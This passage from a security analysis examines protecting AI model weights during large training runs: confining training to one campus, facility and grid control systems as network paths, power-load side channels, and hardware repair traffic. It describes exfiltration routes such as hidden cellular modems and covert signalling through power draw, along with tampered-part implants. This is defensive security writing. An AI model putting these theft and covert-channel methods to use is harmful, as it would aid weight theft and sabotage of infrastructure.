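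Developers can also plan for confinement by putting more of their new capacity on one site. According to Epoch AI, New Carlisle grew from 626 to 910 megawatts of IT power between December 2025 and March 2026. Construction for that increase began much earlier, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. A developer that decides early enough may therefore face little delay.

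Reinforcement learning is harder to confine than the table suggests, because the model's practice attempts can take up most of the time and require a recent copy of the weights. The other three campuses could run these attempts only if the developer sent them the weights over a network or by courier. Otherwise, the attempts and the training have to share one campus.

Real campuses are less equal than those in the example. Epoch AI measures their computing capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work. Abilene has about 1,019,000, Fairwater Atlanta 769,000 and, according to Epoch AI's series for individual sites, Fairwater Wisconsin about 450,000. OpenAI uses all three, and a training run confined to Abilene would have about 46 percent of their combined capacity. OpenAI would give up less than the rest, because Microsoft also uses the two Fairwater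 sites and OpenAI could not have all of their capacity anyway.

### One campus as a target

A confined run has no long link to attack and keeps the weights in fewer places. If, for illustration, each of four sites had an independent 3 percent chance of losing the weights during a run, the chance that at least one would lose them would be about 11 percent. The developer also has fewer people to vet and can put its best guards and investigators at one location.

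A giant campus can still have many people on it, because companies build these sites in stages and start using the first buildings while construction continues. In June 2026, Colossus 2 was already running at an estimated 946 megawatts while the roof of its third building was only half finished. The Ohio campus will open in phases from 2028, and the government expects it to create thousands of jobs. A developer that wants the security advantage of one campus has to keep construction crews well away from the buildings that hold the weights, perhaps for years.

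Concentrating training on one campus also makes a run easier to stop. A fire, a missile or damage to the main gas pipeline could halt every building at once, and data centers in the Gulf have already come under attack. A regional blackout like Spain's in April 2025 could do the same to a campus without its own generators, such as Microsoft's in Atlanta. Replacing a destroyed campus would be slow and expensive. Epoch AI puts the cost of Colossus 2's first 946 megawatts at $35.8 billion.

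Spreading a run across several sites doesn't automatically make it more reliable. In ordinary synchronous training, a failure at any site stops all of them. If each of four sites had a 2 percent chance of a serious outage during the run, the chance of at least one outage would be nearly 8 percent. But the other three sites would have complete copies of the model and could continue more slowly. With a method such as Decoupled DiLoCo, they might not need to stop at all.

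A developer with other campuses can get much of this protection without a link. The SL5 draft allows couriers to take encrypted checkpoints to a second enclave. In a disaster, the developer would lose any work done since the last delivery and would need time to clear other jobs from the second site. The backup is one more copy to guard, but it can stay encrypted and offline until someone needs it.

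Neither confining training to one campus nor spreading it across several sites helps much against subtle sabotage. Someone who corrupts the training data or software at a single campus ruins the only run. When training spans several sites, the averaging step passes corrupted gradients from one site to all the others.

### How much less theft would justify the delay

A developer can compare theft and delay by measuring both in months of lead over its rivals. Let $p_s$ be the chance of theft if the run is spread over several sites and $p_c$ the chance if it is confined. Let $L$ be the lead a theft would cost and $d$ the delay from confinement, both in months. Finally, let $q$ be the added chance that a disaster stops the run and $r$ the months needed to recover. Confinement is worthwhile if

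$$(p_s - p_c)\,L > d + q\,r$$

The gap between the best closed models and the best models that anyone can download gives a rough value for $L$. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts this gap at 6 to 7 months for cyber capabilities. A state could download an equally capable model after about that long, so stealing one would save it roughly 6.5 months.

With that value, and leaving disasters aside for now, confinement must lower the chance of theft by at least 15 percentage points to justify a 30-day delay, and by at least 46 points to justify a 90-day delay. No reduction could justify the nine-month delay in the last row of the table, because it exceeds the lead the developer is trying to protect. In the invented example above, confinement lowers the chance of theft from about 11 percent to 3 percent, which justifies a delay of only about 17 days. But if a determined state had a 50 percent chance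 of stealing the weights from a spread-out run and a 10 percent chance of stealing them from a confined one, a delay of up to 2.6 months would be justified.

Accounting for the risk of disaster raises these thresholds only slightly if the developer has a backup. If the added chance of losing the campus is 1 percent and resuming elsewhere takes two months, the threshold rises by 0.3 percentage points. If there is no backup and rebuilding takes 20 months, it rises by about 3 percentage points.

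$L$ is the least certain number, because a stolen model can do harm unrelated to the developer's lead. For example, a thief could remove its safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. If a developer or government considered a theft as bad as losing 24 months of lead, reducing the risk of theft by about 4 percentage points would justify a 30-day delay. The developer also loses less of its lead during the delay if rivals accept the same rule. For a run that already fits on one campus, $d$ is zero, so even a small reduction in the risk of theft would justify confining it.

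## Building, power and grid systems as network paths into a campus

A training run confined to one campus has no long-distance link to protect, but the campus still has many other outside connections. Computers control its pumps, batteries, generators and doors, and the companies that built this equipment often keep a remote connection for support. The electric utility needs readings from the campus and may need to send it orders. An operator can remove or restrict most of these connections, but doing so requires more staff on site and, in some cases, accepting less power from the grid.

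### Facility systems and who connects to them

A building management system collects readings from equipment around a site and sends commands back. Large campuses often have several, because different contractors install the cooling, the electrical equipment and the locks. AI companies don't publish these details for their own sites, so the table shows arrangements that are common in large facilities generally:

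| System | What it controls | Typical outside connections |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Chillers, pumps, valves, coolant for the racks | Equipment makers, water-treatment contractors |
| Power distribution | Transformers, breakers, meters | The utility, makers of electrical equipment |
| Batteries | Backup power, smoothing of demand | Battery makers, sometimes the grid operator |
| Generators | Turbines, engines, fuel supply | Turbine makers, fuel suppliers |
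| Fire protection | Smoke detectors, alarms, sprinklers or gas | Alarm-monitoring companies, the fire department |
| Door control | Badges, locks, cameras | Security contractors, the company's head office |

With remote support, a turbine maker that sees a bearing begin to vibrate can send a replacement before the turbine fails. Remote support also gives operators access to expertise they may lack, since few employ an expert on every machine they own.

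### From a vendor's laptop to a coolant pump

In a liquid-cooled rack, coolant flows through metal plates on top of the chips. A coolant distribution unit pumps it around and passes the heat to the building's water. A small industrial computer, the controller, sets the pump speeds and valves. A support engineer at the unit's manufacturer might reach that controller by the following route, which the operator can cut at every point:

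1. The engineer logs in to the manufacturer's support service. The campus operator controls neither the laptop nor the service, but can refuse any session that its own staff did not request.
2. The session crosses the internet to a gateway on the campus, or reaches a cellular modem inside the unit. The operator can keep the gateway unplugged between sessions and remove the modem.
3. The gateway leads to a jump host, a computer that all outside support must pass through. Here the operator can record the session, or let the engineer watch the screen while a local technician types.
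4. From the jump host, the session reaches the building management server. Separate networks for each system would keep a cooling contractor away from the breakers and doors.
5. The server sends a command to the controller. Many controllers use older protocols that don't check who sent a command, so the operator should allow only one machine to reach them. On some units, a switch on the front panel also blocks remote commands.
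6. The controller changes the pump speed. Wired limits that software can't override can keep the pumps above a safe minimum, and chips slow down or switch off when they get too hot.

The cooling unit may also report leaks to the software that manages the servers, so that the software can switch off a rack before coolant reaches the electronics. This connection matters more than the pump for protecting the weights. If it runs over a shared network, an intruder in the cooling system could use it to try to enter the training cluster. A relay and a pair of wires can replace the network connection, because they can signal a leak but can't carry a login.

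The vendor is too far away to help in a sudden failure anyway. Suppose a rack uses 120 kilowatts and holds 50 liters of water-based coolant. If the building's water stopped carrying heat away while the rack's pumps kept running, the coolant would warm by 20 degrees Celsius in about 35 seconds. Only automatic controls on site can respond that quickly.

### Power swings during synchronized training

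Accelerators in a synchronous run all pause at once to exchange data, so the site's power demand swings. An Nvidia H100 cuts its power by about 80 percent within milliseconds when it pauses, according to *EasyRider* (2026). Demand also changes abruptly when a job starts, fails or saves a checkpoint. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) warns that such changes can make generators' shafts twist at their natural frequency, which endangers the generators. A campus concentrates these swings at one point, and *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) notes that engineers designed local transformers and protective equipment for much smoother industrial loads.

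*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts the swing at 667 watts per H100 as seen from the grid, or 66.7 megawatts for 100,000 of them. Steps of one to ten seconds repeat at 0.1 to 1 hertz. In that range, generators in one region of a large grid can swing against those in another, and a load that pushes at the same rhythm can make the swing grow. If power simply switches between two levels $\Delta P$ apart, and the chips compute for a share $d$ of each step, the main oscillation has an amplitude of

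$$\Delta P_1 = \frac{2\,\Delta P}{\pi}\,\sin(\pi d)$$

With $d = 0.8$, this gives an amplitude of about 25 megawatts for 100,000 chips. If engineers overlapped more of the communication with computation and raised $d$ to 0.95, the amplitude would fall to less than 7 megawatts. Real loads are less regular. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) distinguishes brief dips at synchronization, bursts of computing with short idle gaps, and a sustained square wave like the one in the formula.

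Operators can smooth demand with software or hardware. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) explores software that starts dummy calculations during the pauses so the chips keep drawing power. This wastes energy. With 700 watts while computing, 100 watts while idle and $d = 0.8$, filling every pause completely would raise a chip's average power by about 21 percent. *EasyRider* instead smooths demand in each rack's power supply, and its prototype spreads an 80 percent drop over tens of seconds.

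To flatten the 66.7-megawatt swing caused by a two-second pause in every ten-second step, the racks together would have to store only about 30 kilowatt-hours, less than many electric cars do. The difficulty is speed, because they would have to absorb that energy at 53 megawatts.

All of these methods work locally. The utility has to know how quickly demand can change, but it can learn that from documents and tests before the campus opens. Power swings are therefore a weak reason for a live data connection to the grid, though they do justify good equipment at the racks.

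### Curtailment in Texas

Curtailment means cutting a customer's demand when the grid is short of power. The best-known American law on curtailing data centers is the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, which lawmakers passed in 2025. Its rules for new connections cover sites above 75 megawatts, unless the state's utility commission sets a lower threshold. It provides for curtailment in several ways:

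- For most large customers that connect after 2025, the local utility must have a protocol for cutting their load during forced outages, and must install any necessary equipment before it connects them.
- ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, can have the utility order a site with large backup generators to run them or reduce its load, once ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy.
- ERCOT must also create a voluntary service that buys reductions from large customers, with at least 24 hours' notice.

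Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* describes the law as a "kill switch" that lets ERCOT disconnect data centers remotely. The text of the law calls for equipment that allows curtailment, but it does not require anyone outside to have network access to the campus. A utility could cut the power by opening a breaker in its own substation, without sending any network traffic to the customer.

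An early ruling under the law suggests that regulators care more about whether a data center can shed load than how it does so. On July 23, 2026, the commission ruled on a data center next to a wind farm. Utility Dive reports that the site must be able to shed its full load within 30 minutes in an emergency, by physically opening a breaker if necessary. The law firm White & Case adds that ERCOT must give at least 60 minutes' warning "when practicable".

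Another Texas rule, the “Batch Zero” framework, does push campuses toward a permanent network connection. Mondaq's *PUCT Approves “Batch Zero” Framework* reports that ERCOT was tracking more than 438,000 megawatts of requests from large customers, nearly 89 percent of it from data centers. The framework gives each site a firm allocation of power that it has no duty to curtail. To draw more, the site can either add its own generation or agree to follow ERCOT's dispatch instructions at all times. ERCOT normally recalculates dispatch about every five minutes, so those instructions are hard to handle by telephone.

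### Reliability rules in the rest of the country

In May 2026 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grid, issued an urgent alert about data centers and other computing loads. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says NERC acted because some customers had dropped large loads, or caused significant oscillations, within seconds, which left grid operators "little or no room for real-time responses".

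The alert, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), asks utilities and grid operators to take seven actions, with no penalty for those that don't. It asks them to collect each site's expected rate of change in demand, its backup-power settings and the purpose of its computing, such as AI training. It also asks them to install fault recorders, which capture voltage and power during a disturbance, or get access to the site's own. Before a site opens, they are to test its connections to SCADA, the systems that utilities use to monitor and operate equipment remotely. But the alert allows instructions to the site to go by "voice, SCADA, or other communication platforms", so a campus with a staffed control room and a telephone could meet that part.

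In July, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) told NERC to file mandatory standards (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). In August, NERC decided to register the owners and operators of such sites separately (Ampyx Cyber, *NERC Computational Load Registration*). The standards passed their final ballot in October and would cover computing loads of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC sent its proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

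Regulators also want sites to "ride through" a brief voltage dip instead of dropping off the grid all at once. Texas approved such rules in July (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC approves ‘ride-through’ rules for data centers*). PJM, the grid operator for much of the Midwest and East Coast, proposed its own in November. PJM said it wants to prevent a repeat of an incident on July 22 (The Vanguard USA, *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*). Ride-through has to work in fractions of a second, so on-site equipment must do it without waiting for an outside command.

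Which customers have their power cut first in an emergency still varies by region. FOX 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* reports that FERC rejected a PJM plan that could have cut large new users first, and left the choice to the states. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) describes new proposals from six regional grid operators. Common tools in these proposals include flexible service for customers that can reduce demand on request.

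### Intrusions through contractors and control systems

In 2013, thieves used a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor to enter the network of the American retailer Target and take about 40 million payment card numbers. The contractor said it used its connection only for billing, contracts and project management. The case therefore shows the danger of a supplier's account on a shared network more than a flaw in cooling equipment, though people often describe it as an attack through the air conditioning.

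In December 2015, intruders attacked three Ukrainian power distributors through their control systems. They took over operators' workstations and opened breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. They also interfered with backup power supplies and flooded a call center with fake calls. Crews restored service within hours, largely by driving to substations and closing the breakers by hand.

Stuxnet, malware that researchers discovered in 2010, infected Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz despite its air gap, probably through a portable drive. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing normal readings, so operators who trusted their screens had no reason to intervene.

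No AI company appears to have reported an intruder reaching a training cluster through facility systems. The three older cases make such a route plausible, but they are little help in estimating how often it would succeed against a company that had separated its networks.

### The reports about power inverters

Inverters convert direct current from solar panels and batteries into the alternating current that the grid uses. In May 2025, Reuters' *Rogue communication devices found in Chinese solar power inverters* reported that American energy officials were reassessing Chinese-made equipment after unexplained communication devices were found inside some of it. The story relied on two unnamed people. One said investigators had also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers.

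pv magazine said it could not verify the Reuters report (*Hidden devices found in Chinese-made inverters in the US*, 2025), and Reuters could not determine how many units the investigators had examined. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the story "short on fact and long on innuendo" (*Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, 2025). A later article by the German broadcaster DW, which relies on the same Reuters report, said there was no known case of anyone using Chinese-made inverters to shut down part of a European grid, but it also quoted a cybersecurity expert who considers the threat real.

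A manufacturer might reuse a circuit board that has a radio, so an undocumented radio doesn't prove sabotage. But many inverters openly include remote access for updates, so the concern doesn't depend on this report. A campus with large batteries should inspect samples of what it buys and check for radio signals near the equipment. The SL5 draft's *ICD 705 Facility Requirements* ban wireless devices in Red Zones, which normally wouldn't include battery yards.

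### Entry, sabotage and leakage

To steal weights through the facility systems, an intruder needs a connection between those systems and the training network. With that connection, a forgotten or hidden cellular modem can bypass the cap on outgoing data. At 50 megabits per second, it could send the 2 terabytes of a trillion-weight model in less than four days. Without the connection, an intruder could still use the modem to reach the batteries, but not the model.

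Someone who controls the pumps, breakers or fire system can stop a training run and perhaps damage equipment without any access to the training network. *EasyRider* points out that the sudden loss of a multi-gigawatt data center can also destabilize the grid. Strictly separating the training network from the building systems' network therefore protects the model, but the campus's exposure to sabotage still depends on how well its pumps and breakers are secured.

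An observer who already has the utility's data can learn about a training run from power readings without any intrusion. The rhythm of the power swings gives the length of a training step, and the total power gives a rough idea of the computing speed. Multiplying the two gives the number of operations per step, which for ordinary models is about six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. At $3 \times 10^{20}$ operations per second and ten seconds per step, the observer could not tell a model with a trillion weights and 500 million tokens per step from one with half as many weights and twice as many tokens. The observer could also see when the run began and ended.

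Malware inside the cluster could go further and send a message by varying the load. If a meter takes $f$ readings a second and can distinguish $L$ levels of power, it can receive at most

$$R = f\,\log_2 L$$

bits per second. With 60 readings a second and 1,000 levels, that is about 600 bits per second. Sending out 8 terabits of weights would take more than 400 years, but a 256-bit encryption key would take less than half a second. Even a billing meter that records one value every 15 minutes could receive the key in under seven hours. These are upper limits, because other loads on the site add noise and the malware would have to control many chips precisely.

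The SL5 draft requires dedicated power conditioning to prevent this kind of analysis. Rack-level smoothing should also help because it blurs rapid changes before they reach the meter, but it can't hide slower patterns, such as a load that is high for one hour and low the next. Some information also leaves through reporting. NERC wants utilities to know whether a site does AI training, and the Texas law requires the customer-specific data that utilities pass to ERCOT to be kept confidential.

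### Which connections can become one-way

The practical test is whether a function needs an answer from outside, and how soon:

| Function | Direction and timing | Can it work without a two-way link? |
|---|---|---|
| Billing meter, fault recorder | Out, after the fact | Yes, on the utility's side of the boundary or through a diode |
| Equipment readings for vendors | Out, continuously | Yes, through a diode |
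| Ride-through, smoothing, pump control | On site, in milliseconds to seconds | Yes, no outside link needed |
| Emergency curtailment | In, about 30 minutes | Yes, by telephone or the utility's own breaker |
| Controller updates | In, a few times a year | Yes, on checked media or through an inward diode |
| Live remote repair | Both ways, in seconds | No, a local technician has to replace it |
| Continuous grid dispatch | Both ways, every few minutes | Only with difficulty |

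A data diode, which passes data in one direction only, suits equipment readings. The turbine maker can still see that a bearing is vibrating but can't send a command to the turbine. However, an outward diode doesn't stop anyone from stealing the model weights. If 100,000 sensors each send a 4-byte value every ten seconds, the diode has to carry at least 320 kilobits per second, enough to send out an 8-terabit model in about 290 days. The operator should keep the readings on a network that has no connection to the weights and cap their volume.

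Live remote repair is hard through a diode, which passes data only one way, because the engineer has to change a setting, watch the effect and change it again. Local operators can do this with the vendor on the telephone, but someone has to be there at all hours. Covering one position around the clock takes about five people, so six specialties would need around 30. All of them need vetting, although a pump technician doesn't need access to the server rooms. Because malware like Stuxnet can falsify readings, operators should also have gauges that work independently of the building management system.

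Asking a campus by telephone to cut its power use looks workable where the deadline is 30 minutes. An operator could hang up, call the grid control room back on a known number to rule out a hoax, save a checkpoint and stop the job. For a trillion-weight model, the checkpoint might be 6 terabytes, which takes one minute to write at 100 gigabytes per second. A dedicated line with a radio as backup would be sensible, given the flood of calls in Ukraine. If nobody answers, the utility can still open its breaker, but the job would stop abruptly.

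Continuous dispatch is the hardest case. At one instruction every five minutes, staff would have to read and carry out 288 instructions a day. The operator could instead run the grid's network connection only to a separate battery or generator plant, which would follow the instructions while the cluster's own demand stayed steady. An intruder on that connection could disrupt the power but would have no path to the weights. However, batteries run down during a long shortage, and the cluster might then have to slow. A campus could also decline dispatch and use only its firm allocation. If that were 600 megawatts at a site that wanted 1,000, the campus would give up 40 percent of the power it wanted.

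## Hardware failures and the repair traffic they create

A training cluster with 100,000 accelerators probably has an interruption at least once an hour. Most of the causes are inside the servers. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, faulty GPU memory caused 155 of 678 unexpected interruptions and cooling problems caused 2. An isolated site can still take deliveries and let technicians in, but it loses the vendor's remote help and can't easily return failed parts. The burden of isolation therefore depends on how often the operator needs to do either.

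### Failure counts from large training runs

The most detailed public count describes hardware that is now old. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days in which Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. The job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of those stops, for example to upgrade firmware or change the data. The other 419 were unexpected:

| Cause | Interruptions | Share |
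|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35.3% |
| GPU memory | 72 | 17.2% |
| Other GPU problems | 48 | 11.5% |
| Software bugs and dependencies | 56 | 13.4% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8.4% |
| Unplanned server maintenance | 32 | 7.6% |
| Other server parts | 21 | 5.0% |
| Unexplained timeouts | 7 | 1.7% |

The percentages here are calculated from the counts of interruptions. Meta's paper gives 30.1 percent for faulty GPUs, but 148 of 419 unexpected interruptions is 35.3 percent. That correction raises the share caused by all GPU problems from the paper's 58.7 percent to 64 percent. Software handled nearly all of the interruptions, and staff had to intervene significantly only three times. The job spent more than 90 percent of its time on useful training.

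Meta's later 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, compared with about 3.8 for Llama 3, if each server holds eight GPUs. The share of interruptions caused by faulty GPU computation fell to 7.4 percent, partly because Meta had become quicker at isolating faulty GPUs. GPU memory was now the largest cause, at 22.9 percent.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports about 55,000 incidents in 778,135 training jobs over three months, sorted by symptom. More than a third were CUDA errors, which appear in Nvidia's GPU software but can start in the hardware or the user's code. Another 17.3 percent were restarts by engineers to change the code or data. The count covers every training job on the platform, whatever its size, so it gives little indication of how often one very large job would stop.

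Companies have since moved to rack-scale systems such as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which joins 72 GPUs through a copper backplane. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, August 2025) reported that the backplane was still unreliable after extensive testing, that the tools for diagnosing it were poor, and that nobody had yet completed a large training run on the system. By May 2026, Araujo and colleagues had described a 50,000-GPU pretraining job on GB200 hardware. When an optical component repeatedly dropped four links, the job lost about a quarter of its speed for a minute and then recovered. Four switches needed rebooting during a 75,000-GPU job, and in the case they show in detail, the reboot itself did not affect the job.

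Those results concern network faults. No company appears to have published a breakdown like Meta's for a rack-scale cluster, so we don't know how often GPUs and their memory fail in these clusters. Memory errors may become more common as chips get more memory. *Leto* (2026) cites a study in which H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as the older A100s. New designs also bring unfamiliar faults, and *SIGMA* (2025) notes that alerting systems built for mature hardware frequently miss them.

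### From 16,384 accelerators to 100,000

If interruptions grow in proportion to the number of accelerators, the Llama 3 rate gives

$$\frac{419}{54}\times\frac{100{,}000}{16{,}384}\approx 47$$

interruptions a day, or one every half hour. This is an extrapolation. It assumes the same hardware and software, and that each added server fails as often as the first ones did. A larger cluster also has more layers of network, and its operator may have learned to remove bad machines sooner.

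Meta's own later figures show how uncertain the result is. The 32,000-GPU rate implies an interruption every 50 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, but Salpekar and colleagues put the interval at 18 minutes. They also found that restarting a job of that size takes up to 10 minutes, so the rate makes a large difference to how much training gets done:

| Basis for the rate | Interruptions per day | Interval | Interruptions in 90 days | Useful time with 10-minute restarts |
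|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job | 29 | 50 minutes | 2,590 | 80% |
| Llama 3 | 47 | 30 minutes | 4,260 | 67% |
| Meta's figure for 100,000 GPUs | 80 | 18 minutes | 7,200 | 44% |

The last column leaves out the work lost since the previous checkpoint. Salpekar and colleagues reduced the stall to 3 minutes in a test on 98,000 GPUs by dividing the run into copies of the model and restarting only the copy that contained the failed server. They estimate that this raises useful time from 44 to 80 percent.

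Many interruptions don't require a new part. *Leto* cites 19 large ByteDance jobs in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures, and a separate 256-GPU study in which it resolved 73 percent. Symptoms can also be misleading, since 41 of the 62 illegal memory accesses in ByteDance's largest jobs came from users' code and 21 from the infrastructure.

Operators also remove hardware that isn't broken. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an analysis of training on 504 GPUs, reports that staff exclude servers for slow performance or as a precaution, as well as for confirmed faults. A slow server may only be affected by congestion. When congestion degrades performance, it lasts 72 minutes on average, according to *MCCL* (2026). The number of interruptions therefore doesn't reliably indicate how many parts leave the building.

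*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a figure from IBM, whose AI clusters had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month. Many of the failures required vendor repair. If those percentages refer to servers, a cluster of 12,500 eight-GPU servers would have 8 to 21 hardware failures a day.

### From alarm to replacement

The route of a failed accelerator varies by company, but an ordinary connected site might handle it like this:

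1. A health check or a crashed job reveals the fault, and software replaces the server with a standby. Nothing has to cross the site's boundary. ByteDance's system doesn't wait for an exact diagnosis here. If quick tests fail to identify the bad machine, it removes a whole group of suspects.
2. The operator tries simple fixes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a fleet of thousands of GPUs in which repair ranges from a software reboot to a power cycle or a handoff to the vendor. Still nothing crosses until the handoff.
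3. The operator uploads error logs so that the vendor can diagnose the fault or approve a warranty claim. Data leaves the site.
4. A technician opens the server. If the technician works for the vendor or a contractor, a person enters, often with a laptop and test equipment. This can take several attempts, because a machine has over 100 replaceable units, according to *HardwareDx* (2026), and the system it describes prescribes a new action when earlier ones have failed.
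5. The failed part goes back to the vendor for testing, repair or credit. A part leaves.
6. A replacement arrives, with firmware already on it. A part enters.
7. The operator tests the repaired server before using it again. In the Beam fleet, this takes 2 to 2.5 hours and stresses the GPUs, the processor and the connections between them. Nothing crosses.

An isolated site can keep the first two steps and the last one unchanged. The other four need a substitute or a checkpoint at the boundary.

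### Which parts keep data without power

What a thief could recover from a returned part depends mostly on its type of memory:

| Part | What it might hold | After the power goes off |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Up to 80 GB of weights and gradients on a standard H100 | Fades, normally within seconds or minutes |
| Server memory | Training data, parts of checkpoints, encryption keys | Fades in the same way |
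| Solid-state drive | Checkpoints, logs, training data | Stays for months or years |
| Firmware chips on boards and network cards | Settings, sometimes keys or passwords | Stays, but usually only megabytes |
| Cables and simple optical parts | Identification and settings | No room for weights |

In 2008, researchers showed that ordinary memory chips could keep readable data for seconds after losing power at room temperature, and much longer when cooled. A thief would have to be at the server to use this, which is a reason to watch technicians and to leave a removed GPU unpowered for a day before shipping it. One GPU would also yield only a fragment of the model, because a trillion-weight model takes up 2 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 25 GPUs.

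Drives are the main problem because one large drive can hold an entire 2-terabyte checkpoint, although operators usually divide a checkpoint among many servers. ByteDance's system also stores backup pieces on a different group of machines from the one that produced them, so a server's drives may hold other servers' shares of the model as well as its own.

Wiping a drive before returning it works only if the drive still accepts commands. Salpekar and colleagues describe a firmware bug that put drives into read-only mode, which would have prevented anyone from overwriting their contents. Encryption mostly solves this problem if the key is stored off the drive, because the operator can delete the key to make the data unreadable. If the drive manages its own key, the operator has to trust its firmware.

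The table may not apply to a part that a state has tampered with. A modified board could be designed to copy an encryption key from memory to a hidden flash chip and then fail, so that the victim ships it out. Nobody has publicly reported such an attack on an AI cluster, but because it is possible, a company worried about top-priority state operations can't assume that every part without a drive is harmless.

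### Spares and technicians on site

The operator needs enough spare servers to cover the ones that are out for repair. If $\lambda$ servers fail each day and each is away for $T$ days, the average number missing is $\lambda T$. Adding a margin of two standard deviations for bad luck gives a stock of

$$S = \lambda T + 2\sqrt{\lambda T}$$

At 20 failures a day, near the top of the range from IBM's figures, about 29 spare servers are enough if technicians on site can replace the faulty part within a day. Those spares would cost $5.5 million at the $190,000 per H100 server that Patel and Nishball report. If the operator had to send each failed server away for a month, it would need about 650 spares, at a cost of $123 million. Stocking parts and having technicians on site to fit them is therefore worth far more than storing spare servers.

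Small clusters need proportionally more spare servers. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a 480-GPU training run that used 60 servers and kept four in reserve, or one for every 15. Splitting a large cluster over several isolated sites also raises the proportion, because each site needs its own spares. Spтare servers can run other jobs until the training run needs them, an arrangement that *AIReSim* (2026) models. At an isolated site, those jobs must also be cleared for the protected network.

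Technicians are affordable too. If all 47 interruptions a day needed two people for two hours, the work would take 188 hours of labor a day, or about 40 full-time technicians after allowing for weekends and leave. This is an overestimate, because many interruptions need only a restart. At 80 interruptions a day, the site would need about 65 technicians. If each cost $250,000 a year (a guess), including vetting and a premium for living near a remote campus, the total would be $10 million to $16 million a year.

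Better networks also make many repairs less urgent. OpenAI has seen several links a minute drop briefly during training without a measurable effect on the job, and doesn't need to repair them immediately. An isolated site could have its own technicians repair such links on a weekly round instead of calling in a contractor at night.

### Visitors, logs and destroyed parts

Some faults will still need an engineer from the manufacturer. The SL5 draft allows escorted visitors into secure areas, but an escort who can't tell a test cable from an implant adds little security. A machine has over 100 replaceable units, which gives a visitor many places to hide an implant. The draft's *Security Architecture Overview* warns that the threat models for commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks, so a company can't rely on the chips to resist tampering. It would be safer to take the server out of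 the training network first, then have a resident technician do the work while the visitor gives instructions.

The manufacturer can help remotely if it gets reviewed logs. Salpekar and colleagues say that the telemetry from their diagnostic tool takes up less than 1 megabyte per GPU, or less than 8 megabytes per server. Sending 8 megabytes under the 254-kilobit-per-second cap discussed earlier would take about four minutes, so reports on 47 servers a day would take a little over three hours. Sending a full copy of one GPU's 80-gigabyte memory, which might contain weights, would take 29 days.

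The cap therefore lets useful logs out and stops memory dumps, but it doesn't stop someone from hiding a key in a log. The operator could reduce that risk by releasing only fixed fields, such as error codes, temperatures and part numbers, and having a person check anything else. This might add hours to a diagnosis, which matters little if a spare has already taken the server's place.

Failed drives are cheap to destroy and replace. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, drives caused 4.4 percent of the interruptions. If they caused the same share in a 90-day run on 100,000 GPUs, between 115 and 320 drives would fail. Even at an assumed $2,000 each, replacing them would cost less than $1 million. Server makers such as Dell and HPE sell contracts that let customers keep failed drives and still get replacements.

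GPUs cost more. If the operator destroyed one GPU for every interruption attributed to a GPU or its memory, it would lose about 820 in 90 days at the rate of Meta's later job, or 2,730 at the Llama 3 rate. An eighth of an H100 server costs about $24,000, so the losses would be $19 million to $65 million. They could be much higher for a rack-scale system if the smallest part the operator can remove is a tray of four GPUs. A GB200 rack costs about $3.1 million and has 18 such trays, so each tray costs up to $172,000. Destroying 820 to 2,730 trays would cost $140 million to $470 million, or up to 9 percent of the price of the whole cluster.

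A company could avoid most of that by destroying only the drives and firmware chips, or by keeping failed trays in a locked store and using them for parts. It would lose some warranty credit, and a manufacturer that never sees its failed parts may take longer to find a defect that affects thousands of other parts.

The draft also calls for physical inspection of new parts and tests for counterfeits and tampering. Buying spares in bulk before a run helps, because an attacker then has no regular deliveries to intercept in order to plant a part. Technicians can also pick from the stock at random, so that nobody outside knows which server will receive which part.

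### Repair at classified supercomputing sites

The US nuclear weapons laboratories have kept large classified computers working for decades. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has more than 44,000 AMD accelerators and moved to classified work in 2025. Its simulations resemble training in that thousands of machines work in step and restart from checkpoints after a failure.

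Tender documents for earlier Livermore machines called for a stock of spare parts on site and vendor support staff who could hold security clearances. Classified sites also generally destroy storage that has held secrets, and the NSA's standard for solid-state drives is to grind them into particles about 2 millimeters across. These are the measures costed above.

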